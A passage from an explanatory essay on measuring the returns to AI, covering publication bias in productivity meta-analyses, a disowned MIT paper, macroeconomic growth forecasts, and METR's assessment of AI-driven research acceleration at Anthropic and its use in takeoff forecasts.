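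They also seem to have expected owners to gain more than workers. In a 2024 version of the paper, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, occupations with one standard deviation more exposure had 8% fewer job ads and 0.6% lower hourly wages, relative to other occupations. Workers in exposed jobs therefore don't appear to have received the gain as higher pay.

Actual profits are better evidence than share prices. According to Eisfeldt and colleagues, gross profitability rose more at companies exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release, in data through the third quarter of 2024. The rise was larger where AI could do a job's core tasks rather than its side tasks, which fits their view that companies saved money by replacing labour. Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, notes that earnings rose but revenues apparently didn't. Analysts likewise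 raised their earnings forecasts but not their sales forecasts.

Staff cuts after the pandemic could also explain lower costs without higher sales. Many companies with large office and programming staffs hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back in 2023, so their job ads would have fallen and their profits recovered even without ChatGPT. Comparing each company with its own past doesn't remove this effect, because the cuts came at about the same time as ChatGPT.

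Gross profit is also an incomplete measure of the return to AI. It is revenue minus the direct cost of the goods or services sold, which usually excludes head-office salaries and many software subscriptions. A company could therefore report a higher gross profit even if it spent the whole gain on AI.

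## Correcting for results that are not published

All the estimates so far come from published results. If people publish large gains from AI more readily than small gains or losses, the average published estimate will be too high even when each study is sound. Economists call this publication bias.

Suppose many teams study the invented industry with methods that remove all selection bias, so their estimates average 1 point, the true return. Each team publishes only if its estimate is positive and statistically significant, which means at least 1.96 times its standard error.

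| Standard error of the estimate | Share of teams that publish | Average published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 98% | 1.0 points |
| 1 point | 17% | 2.5 points |
| 3 points | 5% | 7.1 points |

Nearly all the teams with precise estimates publish, so their average is right. A team with a standard error of 3 points, roughly what the college instrument gave with 1,000 firms, can publish only if it finds a return of at least 5.9 points. Finding a return that high takes a lot of luck, so the published estimates from these less precise teams are too high on average.

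### Who holds results back

In *Do robots boost productivity?*, a review of research on industrial robots, Schneider (2025) describes two ways researchers cause this bias. Some never write up a weak or unexpected result. Others try different control variables or samples until they get a statistically significant one, a practice known as p-hacking. P-hacking needn't be dishonest. An economist who expects technology to raise productivity may treat a negative estimate as a sign of a mistake and keep checking the analysis until the estimate turns positive. Journals add to the bias when their referees prefer clear results that fit accepted theory.

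Vendors and their customers have other reasons to hold results back. A company that sells AI gains nothing by publicising the customers it failed, so it leaves them out of its case studies. Researchers who want a company's internal records usually need its permission, and sometimes its approval before they publish. A company may refuse because it is embarrassed that its AI project failed, or because the project succeeded and it doesn't want rivals to copy it. Refusals by successful companies make AI look *less* profitable than it is.

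The tests described below were designed mainly for the first problem, researchers who need a significant result. They work because a small study has to find a large effect for its result to be significant. A vendor with records on millions of users gets a precise estimate every time, so the published estimates may look normal even if it withholds the disappointing ones.

### The funnel plot and its regression

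A funnel plot shows each estimate as a dot, with the size of the effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. The dots spread out more towards the bottom, where estimates are less precise. They should spread equally to both sides, because sampling error is as likely to raise an estimate as to lower it. If researchers discard small and negative results, there will be fewer dots at the bottom left.

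A regression can measure how lopsided the funnel is:

estimate = b₀ + b₁ × standard error + random error

The intercept, b₀, is the expected estimate from a perfectly precise study, one with a standard error of zero. Such a study doesn't need luck to reach significance, so researchers use the intercept as the average corrected for publication bias. The slope, b₁, is how much the estimates rise as they become less precise. It should be zero if nobody holds results back and the studies are otherwise alike. Researchers usually give more weight to precise estimates.

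The straight line is exactly right when AI has no effect. In that case, if teams published only significant gains, their average published estimate would be about 2.3 times the standard error at every level of precision, so the line would correctly start at zero. But when AI does have an effect, the line corrects too much. In the table above, the bias is close to zero for precise studies and grows quickly as precision falls. A straight line fitted to those three averages, weighted by precision, has an intercept of about 0.5 points, half the true return.

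The common alternative uses the square of the standard error:

estimate = b₀ + b₁ × (standard error)² + random error

This curve is nearly flat for precise studies and steepens for less precise ones, as the bias does in the table. Fitted to the same three averages, it gives the correct return of 1.0. But it would also give about 0.6 if the true return were zero. Researchers therefore tend to fit the straight line first and use the squared version only if the line's intercept is clearly above zero.

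### Is the average gain 26%, 17% or 7%?

Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, applied both corrections to research on how generative AI affects people's work. They found 45 studies of real work tasks and could express the results of 41 as percentage changes, which gave them 1,161 estimates. In 33 of the 41, researchers had assigned access to AI at random. Programming was the most common task, but others included advertising, customer support, tutoring and running a start-up. The studies measured how much or how well people worked, not what their employers earned.

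The simple mean of the estimates is a gain of 26.2%, but the median is only 14.7%, so some very large estimates pull up the mean. Readers who rely on abstracts would see an even higher average gain, about 33% across the 20 abstracts that included a percentage.

The average effect depends heavily on how the estimates are weighted. Coupé and Wu prefer a model in which the true effect varies between and within studies, and in which estimates from one study can share the same errors. It gives an average of 16.7%. Assuming that every study measures exactly the same effect would put almost all the weight on the most precise estimates and give an average of 1.5%, but there is no reason to expect AI to help a programmer and a short-story writer equally.

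They then corrected this average for publication bias. The last column below shows the result of each equation for a study with a standard error of 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

| | Intercept | Slope | Expected estimate at a standard error of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7% | none | 16.7% |
| Standard error | 7.4% | 1.512 | 22.5% |
| Squared standard error | 16.7% | 0.611 | 17.3% |

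For the straight line, the calculation is

0.074 + 1.512 × 0.10 = 0.225

A study of that precision would, on average, report a gain of 22.5%, about three times the 7.4% that a perfectly precise study would report. If publication bias explains the whole slope, about 15 of those 22.5 points come from selective publishing and 7.4 from AI.

Coupé and Wu still prefer 16.7%. The straight line's intercept was clearly above zero, so they followed the usual procedure and used the squared version. That version's slope could easily be due to chance, and they conclude there is little sign that publication bias is a major factor.

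The squared version doesn't independently confirm the 16.7% average, because it returns that number only by detecting almost nothing to correct. Squaring also gives the least precise studies much more influence over the curve's shape. A standard error of 1.0 is ten times as large as one of 0.1, but its square is a hundred times as large, so a few very imprecise estimates can flatten the curve where most of the studies are. The straight line also appears to fit the data better. Its AIC, the measure of fit that Coupé and Wu used to choose their preferred average, is −71, compared with 10 for the squared version, and lower is better. This comparison is rough, and a good fit can't establish that publication bias caused the slope. But it is a reason to keep both numbers and say that AI raised productivity on these tasks by somewhere around 7% to 17% on average.

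### Honest reasons for a lopsided funnel

Small studies can find larger effects even when no results are withheld. Researchers who expect a large effect recruit fewer people because they don't need many to detect it. Small experiments also tend to use short, well-defined tasks that suit AI. Their organisers can make sure everyone knows how to use the tool, whereas a study of a whole company includes the employees who ignored the training.

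Converting results into percentages can also make a funnel plot asymmetric. Suppose two studies each find that AI helps people write one extra report a week, with a standard error of half a report. If people in the first study used to write two reports a week, the gain is 50%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. If people in the second used to write ten, the gain is 10%, with a standard error of 5 points. The second study then appears to be more precise and to find a smaller effect, only because its numbers were divided by ten instead of two.

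This may explain part of the 7.4%. Coupé and Wu repeated their analysis using a measure based on the correlation between AI use and performance, which doesn't depend on the starting level. Their preferred average on that measure was 0.109, and the straight-line correction lowered it only to 0.093. The slope was still large in simpler models, which don't account for many estimates coming from the same study.

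### Programmers, and people working with AI

Two reviews have the same difficulty. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) covers programmers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers experiments on people working with generative AI at any kind of task. Its AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the numbers, then repeat the search on a schedule to keep the average current.

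| | Evidence | Average gain from AI | Less precise studies find more? | Papers outside peer-reviewed venues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupé and Wu, May 2025 | 1,161 estimates from 41 studies | 16.7% | Yes with the straight line, unclear with the squared version | Included |
| Maier and colleagues, May 2026 | 16 estimates from 14 studies | 0.33 standard deviations | Yes | Included |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, October 2026 | 1,955 estimates from 420 papers | 0.53 standard deviations | Yes | Excluded |

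The newer averages express the difference between people with and without AI in standard deviations of the outcome, not as a percentage. Suppose a programming task takes an hour on average. A gain of 0.33 saves about 10 minutes, or 17%, if the standard deviation is 30 minutes, but only about 3 minutes, or 6%, if it is 10 minutes. An average of 0.53 therefore doesn't show that AI became more useful after Coupé and Wu's review.

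The researchers in both newer reviews also tried trim-and-fill. This method estimates how many studies are missing from the thin side of the funnel, adds mirror images of studies on the other side and recalculates the average. It added no studies in either review, even though the regression had shown a clearly lopsided funnel.

Maier and colleagues take this to mean that the studies really do differ, which their other results partly support. The average gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 inside companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and neither of the last two was distinguishable from zero. A mix of small laboratory experiments and large studies of real projects would produce a lopsided funnel even without publication bias. But Vaccaro and colleagues are right to warn that trim-and-fill can't settle the question, because it can miss a real gap when true effects vary this much.

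Poor study design may also contribute to the tilt. The studies that Maier and colleagues rated as less prone to bias found an average gain of 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the others, although chance could explain that difference. For a manager, the cause of the tilt matters less than the difference between laboratories and companies. Even if no study is missing, the pooled 0.33 is a poor forecast for a software firm, because only three of the studies took place inside companies.

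Averages in this field go out of date quickly, so the self-updating review uses automatic searches to add new papers soon after they appear. This doesn't correct for unpublished results. Vaccaro and colleagues accept only peer-reviewed papers in English, so their average leaves out any result that a journal rejected or that nobody submitted. The automation seems to be reasonably accurate. When a second AI model from another company rechecked 30 papers at each stage, its decisions matched 90% of those on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no errors in the numbers it checked.

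In experiments that also tested the AI on its own, the same review found that people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Research on firms rarely includes this comparison. The 0.53 figure compares people using AI with people working without it, so it would mislead a firm that could hand a task entirely to AI.

### What happened with robots

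Robots are a useful precedent because economists have studied them for longer than AI, often by following individual firms. Schneider collected 1,849 estimates of how industrial robots affect productivity from 85 studies, 43 of them firm-level. Schneider works for VDMA, an association of German machinery makers, which would not have wanted the disappointing result.

To compare such different studies, Schneider converted each estimate into a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely robot use and productivity move together after accounting for the study's controls. The simple average was 0.093, above the 0.07 that a common guideline sets as the minimum for a small effect. Giving precise estimates more weight reduced the average to 0.010, and the straight-line correction reduced it to 0.007 or less. The line's slope was between 2.1 and 3.1, and researchers in this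 field consider publication bias severe when the slope is above 2.

The studies also report suspiciously many estimates that only just pass the threshold of 1.96 standard errors, which suggests that researchers or journals favoured significant results. Schneider fitted a model to estimate how likely each kind of result is to be published. In this model, a significant loss was almost 20 times less likely to be published than a significant gain, and a gain too small to be significant was about 6 times less likely. In a more flexible version, a significant loss was about 6 times less likely to be published than a significant gain, but this estimate was very uncertain.

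Real differences between studies are a less plausible explanation here than they are for generative AI. When Schneider compared estimates only within the same study, the slope was still 3.1. The bias also remained among firm-level estimates (slope 1.9) and among estimates that used an instrument (slope 2.6). Instruments make estimates less precise, so researchers who use them need a larger effect to have a significant result to publish.

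Robots could still be useful even though the corrected correlation is so small. In the invented industry, where AI adds a full point to adopters' margins, the correlation between AI use and margins without selection bias would be only about 0.05, because margins vary so much for other reasons. Schneider's firm-level figure of 0.0075 is much lower, and in that industry would correspond to a return of about 0.15 points. The studies that relate percentage changes in robots to percentage changes in productivity are easier to interpret. After correction, they imply that doubling the number of robots raises productivity by about 0.2%.

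Estimates for earlier information technology also shrank. According to Schneider, Polák's 2017 review put the effect of computers and communications technology on firms' productivity at less than a tenth of what Stiroh's 2005 review had found. Polák corrected for publication bias but also had newer studies, so the correction alone may not explain the whole drop.

### Profit has no such review

As of December 2026, there appears to be no review that pools firm-level estimates of AI's effect on profit. The reviews of generative AI cover people's performance on tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues say that their averages don't establish how AI affects organisations.

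The profit estimates described earlier may be too few to pool, and they don't share a measure of profit. A common rule of thumb is that a funnel plot needs at least ten studies, and even ten would leave the slope very uncertain. Readers can't correct these estimates for publication bias, but they can ask whether the researchers registered a plan before seeing the results, how many outcomes they examined, and whether a company that supplied the data could have stopped publication.

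The size of the bias from unpublished results is unknown, and it could be larger for estimates of AI's effect on profit than for estimates of its effect on task time. Profit is noisier than task time, and when the same rule determines which results are published, noisier published estimates exaggerate the effect more.

### Errors that every study shares

Even a perfect correction for publication bias removes only the error that comes from missing results. Suppose 50 teams each compare adopters with other firms in the invented industry, make no adjustment for selection and publish whatever they find. Their estimates will form a symmetrical funnel around 5 points, and the regression will have a slope of zero and an intercept of 5. Although no results are missing, 4 of those 5 points are selection bias. Adding more such studies would not reduce that bias, just as adding more firms to a single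 study would not.

The corrections can even make the estimate worse when better methods are less precise. Suppose one study compares adopters with other firms in a large database and finds 5 points, with a standard error of 0.1. A small randomised trial, which is more trustworthy because of its method, finds 1 point, with a standard error of 1. The usual weights, one divided by the squared standard error, give the database study 100 times as much weight as the trial, so the average is 4.96. A straight line through the two estimates, plotted against their standard errors, has an intercept of 5.4, which is further from the truth than either study's estimate.

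Grouping studies by method can help only if some of the methods work. Schneider found that robot studies with methods meant to deal with selection gave much the same results as the rest, once other differences between the studies were accounted for. Schneider suggests that selection may not have mattered much, or that the methods may have failed to remove it. The pooled data can't show which explanation is right.

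Most of the studies in Coupé and Wu's review assigned AI at random, so this kind of selection is less of a concern for their average. But people who agree to take part in an experiment may differ from a firm's other workers, and tasks short enough to fit into one may differ from the firm's other work. These differences may run in the same direction in every study.

### The materials paper that MIT disowned

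Tests for missing studies also assume that the published ones are genuine. In November 2024, an MIT doctoral student posted a paper called "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation". It described how an AI tool for designing materials had affected more than 1,000 researchers at a large, unnamed American company. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the paper reported that researchers with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations.

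The student's paper looked like ideal evidence on the return to AI because it seemed to follow the technology from the laboratory to new products inside a real company. The student submitted it to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading economics journal.

On May 16, 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked the site hosting the paper and the journal to withdraw it, and said the student was no longer at MIT. It didn't publish the findings of its internal review, citing privacy law. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists who were thanked in the paper, said they had raised concerns with the university. They went public because the paper was affecting discussions and projections about AI and science even though no journal had published it.

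By then, less than six months after the paper appeared, other work had already cited it dozens of times, according to *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists The Economist, The Wall Street Journal, the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress among those that cited it.

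Six weeks before MIT's announcement, the central bank's president cited the paper in a speech, *The transformative power of AI* (Lagarde, 2025), as evidence that AI helps the best performers most when tasks are complex. She also cited two other studies for this point, including the trial with Kenyan business owners, so the claim didn't depend on the disowned paper alone.

In March 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* summarised three studies for members of Congress. An updated version, issued on the day of MIT's announcement, summarised only two, presumably leaving out the materials paper.

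A funnel plot would not have exposed the problem. The regression tests for missing results, and the usual weights give a study with unreliable data *more* influence over the average if it reports a small standard error. Outsiders also couldn't easily check the data with the company, because it was unnamed. The paper is not among the 45 studies that Coupé and Wu reviewed, so their averages don't need revising because of it.

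## Using the estimates in forecasts of growth and AI takeoff

To forecast AI's effect on a whole economy, economists need to know how much AI improves the work it is used for and what share of the economy's work that will be. Studies of tasks and firms help economists estimate the improvement, within the limits described so far, but are much less helpful for estimating the share.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies the two:

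TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises total factor productivity (TFP) in proportion to that part's size. If AI makes a tenth of the economy's tasks 20% cheaper, TFP rises by 2%.

### A gain of 0.66% in ten years

Acemoglu starts from a study that had GPT-4 judge how much of each work task AI could do. About 20% of American work is exposed to AI if we count only tasks where AI could do more than half of the activities and weight occupations by their total pay. Another study found that using AI for computer vision would be profitable in 23% of the tasks that suit it. Acemoglu applies that figure to all exposed work and calculates that AI affects 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years.

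The cost saving comes from two experiments. People finished short writing tasks 40% faster with ChatGPT, and customer-service staff worked about 14% faster with an AI assistant. The average is 27%, but that applies only to labour, which makes up 53.5% of the cost of the exposed work. The overall saving is therefore 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%, and

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu considers even this too high, because both experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Assuming that AI saves only about a quarter as much on harder tasks lowers the gain to 0.53%.

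Coupé and Wu point out that two experiments are a weak basis for a national forecast. Across 41 studies, they found an average productivity gain of 16.7%, or 7.4% after the stricter correction for unpublished results. A productivity gain has to be converted into a cost saving before it can go into the formula. A worker who becomes 25% more productive does the same work in 1/1.25 = 80% of the time, which saves 20%. In general, a gain of g lowers cost by g/(1 + g).

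| Source of the labour saving | Labour saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's two experiments | 27% | 0.66% |
| Pooled gain of 16.7% | 14.3% | 0.35% |
| Pooled gain of 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.17% |

The lower forecasts aren't necessarily better. Firms will probably use AI first on the tasks where it saves the most, so an average over every task researchers happened to test may be too low for the 4.6%. But some of the pooled gains are improvements in quality, which don't make the work cheaper.

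### Why another forecast is ten times as high

Aghion and Bunel (2024) use the same formula in *AI and Growth* and expect AI to add about 0.68 percentage points to annual TFP growth, which is roughly the total gain Acemoglu expects over a decade.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Their range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 18.5% to 68% |
| Share of that where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 23% to 80% |
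| Labour saving | 27% | 40% | 27% to 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | not varied |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.65% to 12.4% |

Most of the disagreement is about how much work AI will affect. Multiplying the first two rows gives 4.6% of tasks for Acemoglu and 30% for Aghion and Bunel, which is 6.5 times as many. Aghion and Bunel's cost savings are only 1.6 times as large as Acemoglu's. If AI affects 30% of tasks, even the smallest saving in the earlier table, 6.9%, gives a TFP gain of 1.1%, which is more than Acemoglu's original forecast and more than the 1.0% that a 40% saving would give if AI affected only 4.6% of tasks.

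Better estimates of the return to AI would therefore not resolve most of this disagreement. A study of adopters measures AI's effects where firms already use it, but it can't show how many tasks AI will be good enough and cheap enough to take on by the 2030s.

Acemoglu's 23% is the weaker of the two assumptions about profitability. It describes computer vision, and Aghion and Bunel object that it doesn't account for AI becoming cheaper over the decade. They reach 50% by assuming that computing costs keep falling by 22% a year. Acemoglu answers that firms also pay for programming and data, not just chips, and that even raising the 23% to 30% would lift the forecast only to about 0.9%.

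But Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from research on the abilities that jobs require, and it covers a much wider range of work than the 20%. They apply a 40% saving to all of the work where using AI would be profitable, although that figure comes from experiments on programming, short pieces of writing and customer service. AI probably saves less on the work that only the broader definition includes.

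Aghion and Bunel also base a forecast on past technologies. Productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% in the 1920s, as electricity spread through factories, and they suggest that AI could add the same 1.3 points. When they use the American computer boom instead, they get 0.8 points. In both cases they attribute the whole acceleration to the new technology, as the analyst attributes the whole 5-point gap in the invented industry to AI.

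### Extending early adopters' returns to everyone else

Forecasters who start from firm-level estimates often assume that later adopters will gain as much as early ones. Suppose AI adds 1 percentage point to the margins of the invented industry's 400 adopters, but would add only half a point at the next 300 firms and nothing at the last 300. A forecaster who expects 1 point everywhere predicts that the industry's average margin will rise by another 0.6 points when the other 600 firms adopt, but it would actually rise by 0.15 points. The forecast would be wrong by the same amount even if the estimate for the first 400 firms were exactly right.

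The same mistake can occur within a firm, when a manager assumes that twice as much AI will bring twice the gain. In *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, Louis Agyekum builds diminishing returns into 20,000 artificial firms. Their productivity gain depends on how intensively they use AI, on a scale u from 0 to 1:

gain = 0.20 × (1 − e^(−6u)) / (1 − e^(−6))

A firm at 0.2 on this scale gains about 14%, and a firm at 1 gains 20%. A forecaster who had data only on the lighter users and assumed that gains rise in proportion to use would predict a 70% gain for the heaviest users.

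Agyekum then tests whether an analyst who sees only the firms' accounts and staffing could detect the flattening. The test compares firms by their exposure, meaning the share of their payroll that went to jobs suited to AI before ChatGPT came out. Each extra standard deviation of exposure raised productivity by an estimated 1.4% below the median and 0.4% above it. The test detected the flattening in 93% of repeated simulations, but in the main simulation it found only about 70% of the true difference between the two slopes, partly because noise in the measure of exposure obscures some of the flattening.

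Agyekum chose the curve, so these numbers show that the method can find diminishing returns where they exist, but they are not estimates for real firms. We don't yet know whether returns diminish at real firms. Agyekum plans to apply the method to Canadian tax and employment records.

Later adopters could gain more than early ones, because they can buy cheaper and better tools and copy what worked elsewhere instead of paying for failed experiments. The case for diminishing returns is strongest when firms freely choose whether to adopt the same technology at a given moment, since those with the most to gain adopt first, and weaker when the technology changes between waves of adopters.

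### Estimates from older models

A forecast for 2035 based on studies of early AI tools may be far too low, because the technology has changed a great deal since. Acemoglu's writing experiment used a 2022 version of ChatGPT, and most of the studies that Coupé and Wu pooled tested early versions of ChatGPT or GitHub's Copilot, an assistant that completes lines of code. Today's AI agents can finish whole software projects. METR's trials with developers went from showing a clear slowdown to showing a probable speed-up within about a year.

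Gains in the early months of use can also understate later ones. Aghion and Bunel report that the customer-service staff's productivity had risen by 14% after one month with the assistant and by about 25% after three. A J-curve in a firm's productivity would also make forecasts based on early results too low, if the later gains do arrive.

Errors in the inputs multiply, so if better models doubled both the share of tasks affected and the saving on each task, Acemoglu's forecast would rise fourfold, to about 2.7%. Better models may save more on tasks that AI already does, take on new tasks, or both. These changes affect growth differently, and forecasters can't tell from studies of older models how much of each to expect, so a standard allowance for progress won't correct the forecast.

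### What American productivity data show so far

One check is whether the gains have appeared in national statistics. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth has been small so far. American productivity growth picked up in recent years, but they attribute this mostly to causes that came before generative AI spread. They completed most of the analysis in June 2026, and their views are not necessarily the Federal Reserve's.

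National data have an advantage over comparisons between firms, because one firm's gain at a rival's expense cancels out in the total. But they can't rule out a worthwhile return. If AI did a tenth of the economy's work and made that work 5% more productive over two years, it would add only 0.25 percentage points a year to national productivity growth. Productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for unrelated reasons.

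They also lack a counterfactual. Productivity growth might have slowed without AI, in which case a flat trend would conceal a gain. Carollo and colleagues think it likely that AI will eventually have large and lasting effects on productivity, and note that most firms still use it lightly or not at all. Their results are evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed American productivity, but they don't contradict a forecast of large gains by the 2030s.

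### Growth from adoption and growth from research

All the forecasts above concern AI that helps produce ordinary goods and services. Aghion and Bunel explain that such AI raises growth only temporarily. Once every firm uses AI and has reorganised around it, productivity is higher but grows at its old rate again. Their estimate excludes AI that helps people discover new ideas, which could raise the growth rate permanently.

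Acemoglu also leaves out AI's effect on science, because he thinks AI is unlikely to transform science on a large scale within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this removes the most important channel from a paper about AI's effect on the whole economy. The objection has since become stronger. Carollo and colleagues write that AI already appears to be speeding up research, and cite the recent "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize.

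A takeoff, meaning a rapid acceleration driven by AI itself, would come from AI research. If AI speeds up this research, the improved AI can speed it up further. Progress accelerates only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. A laboratory that always works at twice its old speed makes two years of progress every year, but it doesn't accelerate.

Suppose a laboratory needs 12 months for the first step of progress, and each step takes three quarters as long as the one before. The steps take 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on, and even infinitely many steps would fit into four years. Something would stop the process before then, but AI could improve enormously first. If each step instead takes 10% longer than the last, because the easy discoveries run out, progress slows despite the help from AI. Diminishing returns therefore matter here too, but the relevant returns are those to AI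 research, not those to using AI at a bank or a furniture factory.

### METR inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

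METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The measurement behind this estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

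METR also judged that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. The rest of the case for a takeoff depends heavily on this estimate, which needs the same scrutiny as an estimate from any other firm.

The only comparison is with Anthropic's own past, so the 80% depends on a view of how fast Anthropic would have progressed without more help from AI. If its researchers had discovered a better training method on their own in early 2026, scores would have risen faster and AI might be credited for it, as route planning was at the parcel carrier. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, wasn't the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably did contribute in late 2025. The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction, because Anthropic's staff presumably used some AI during the earlier period, so the "normal"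 pace already includes that help.

Other developers can't provide a clean comparison because they also use AI in their research. When METR included their models, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations, according to Bot Mutiny, are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

### How far the result extends

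An AI laboratory is about as well placed to benefit from AI as any firm. Its staff know the technology better than anyone, much of their work is programming, and they can use models that nobody outside has. An investor who used a doubling at Anthropic to predict what AI would do for an insurer would be making an extreme version of the early-adopter mistake.

For a takeoff forecast, though, the laboratory is the right place to look, because a takeoff could begin at one or two companies while most firms gained little. The forecaster then needs to know whether Anthropic resembles the other leading laboratories, and a study of one company can't show that.

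The tests are a bigger limitation, because they consist of tasks with clear goals and checkable answers, such as a mathematical problem or a program that has to run correctly. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it's unclear how far the result applies to more complicated work. A model could improve twice as fast on such tests without improving twice as fast at deciding which research is worth doing, or at running a project for six months. Models also score close to the maximum on many of the tests, which makes progress harder to measure.

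Anthropic's index is in one respect better evidence than most studies of programmers, because it measures the finished models. A bottleneck between writing code and training a better model would already have lowered the score. Counting lines of code measures an early stage of the work, and in the GitHub data most of the gain disappeared before release.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated reason was to avoid helping other developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, so this differs from a company suppressing an unwelcome result, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter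 most for a takeoff. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but most of the evidence for this finding is unpublished.

It is hard to say which answer Anthropic would have preferred, because a large speed-up makes its products look impressive but also brings the company closer to the danger thresholds in its own safety policy. Its public risk report in August had said that AI wasn't yet speeding up research "by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, though Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning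 threshold by then. In this case, Anthropic's public wording made the speed-up sound smaller than its own central estimate.

METR didn't accept payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. It acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. The result also doesn't seem to be what researchers expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

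### From a doubled pace to a forecast for 2027

Five days after METR's report, the forecasting group AI Futures Project moved its predictions earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up its AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

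They infer from METR's report that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The two headline numbers give a similar result, since if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling and the causes multiply, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8 = 1.74. The table applies the same calculation to the rest of the range that METR considers plausible.

| Total acceleration | AI's contribution if it caused half | AI's contribution if it caused 80% |
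|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |

Small differences in the estimated speed-up become large ones in a forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, posted in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) projected the speed-up in coding by assuming that the part above 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate. Suppose the same rule holds for AI research as a whole and that AI made it 1.2 times as fast in May 2026, a figure also considered in the November update. If the speed-up was 1.7 by November, the part above 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, and a year later research would be about 9.6 times as fast, which looks like a takeoff. If the speed-up was only 1.3 in November, as METR's figure for all developers implies, research a year later would be 1.7 times as fast, which doesn't look like one.

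Lifland and colleagues use several methods. The simpler ones give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7, gives February 2027. This agreement is less reassuring than it would be among independent studies, because several of the methods use METR's estimate and others use what laboratories report about their own automation. Lifland and colleagues warn that these self-reports may be too optimistic, a reasonable worry given how badly the developers METR studied in 2025 misjudged their own speed.

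The August inputs also included AI companies' revenue, which measures what customers pay for AI and can differ from what they gain from it. A firm that buys AI for fear of falling behind adds as much to that revenue as one that profits from it, so using revenue as an input can bring an error about the return to AI directly into a takeoff forecast.

The group's record gives some idea of how wrong such forecasts can be, in either direction. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, overestimated the pace of progress in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. In August 2026 the group underestimated the pace, when even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November.

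### Does weak evidence from firms count against a takeoff?

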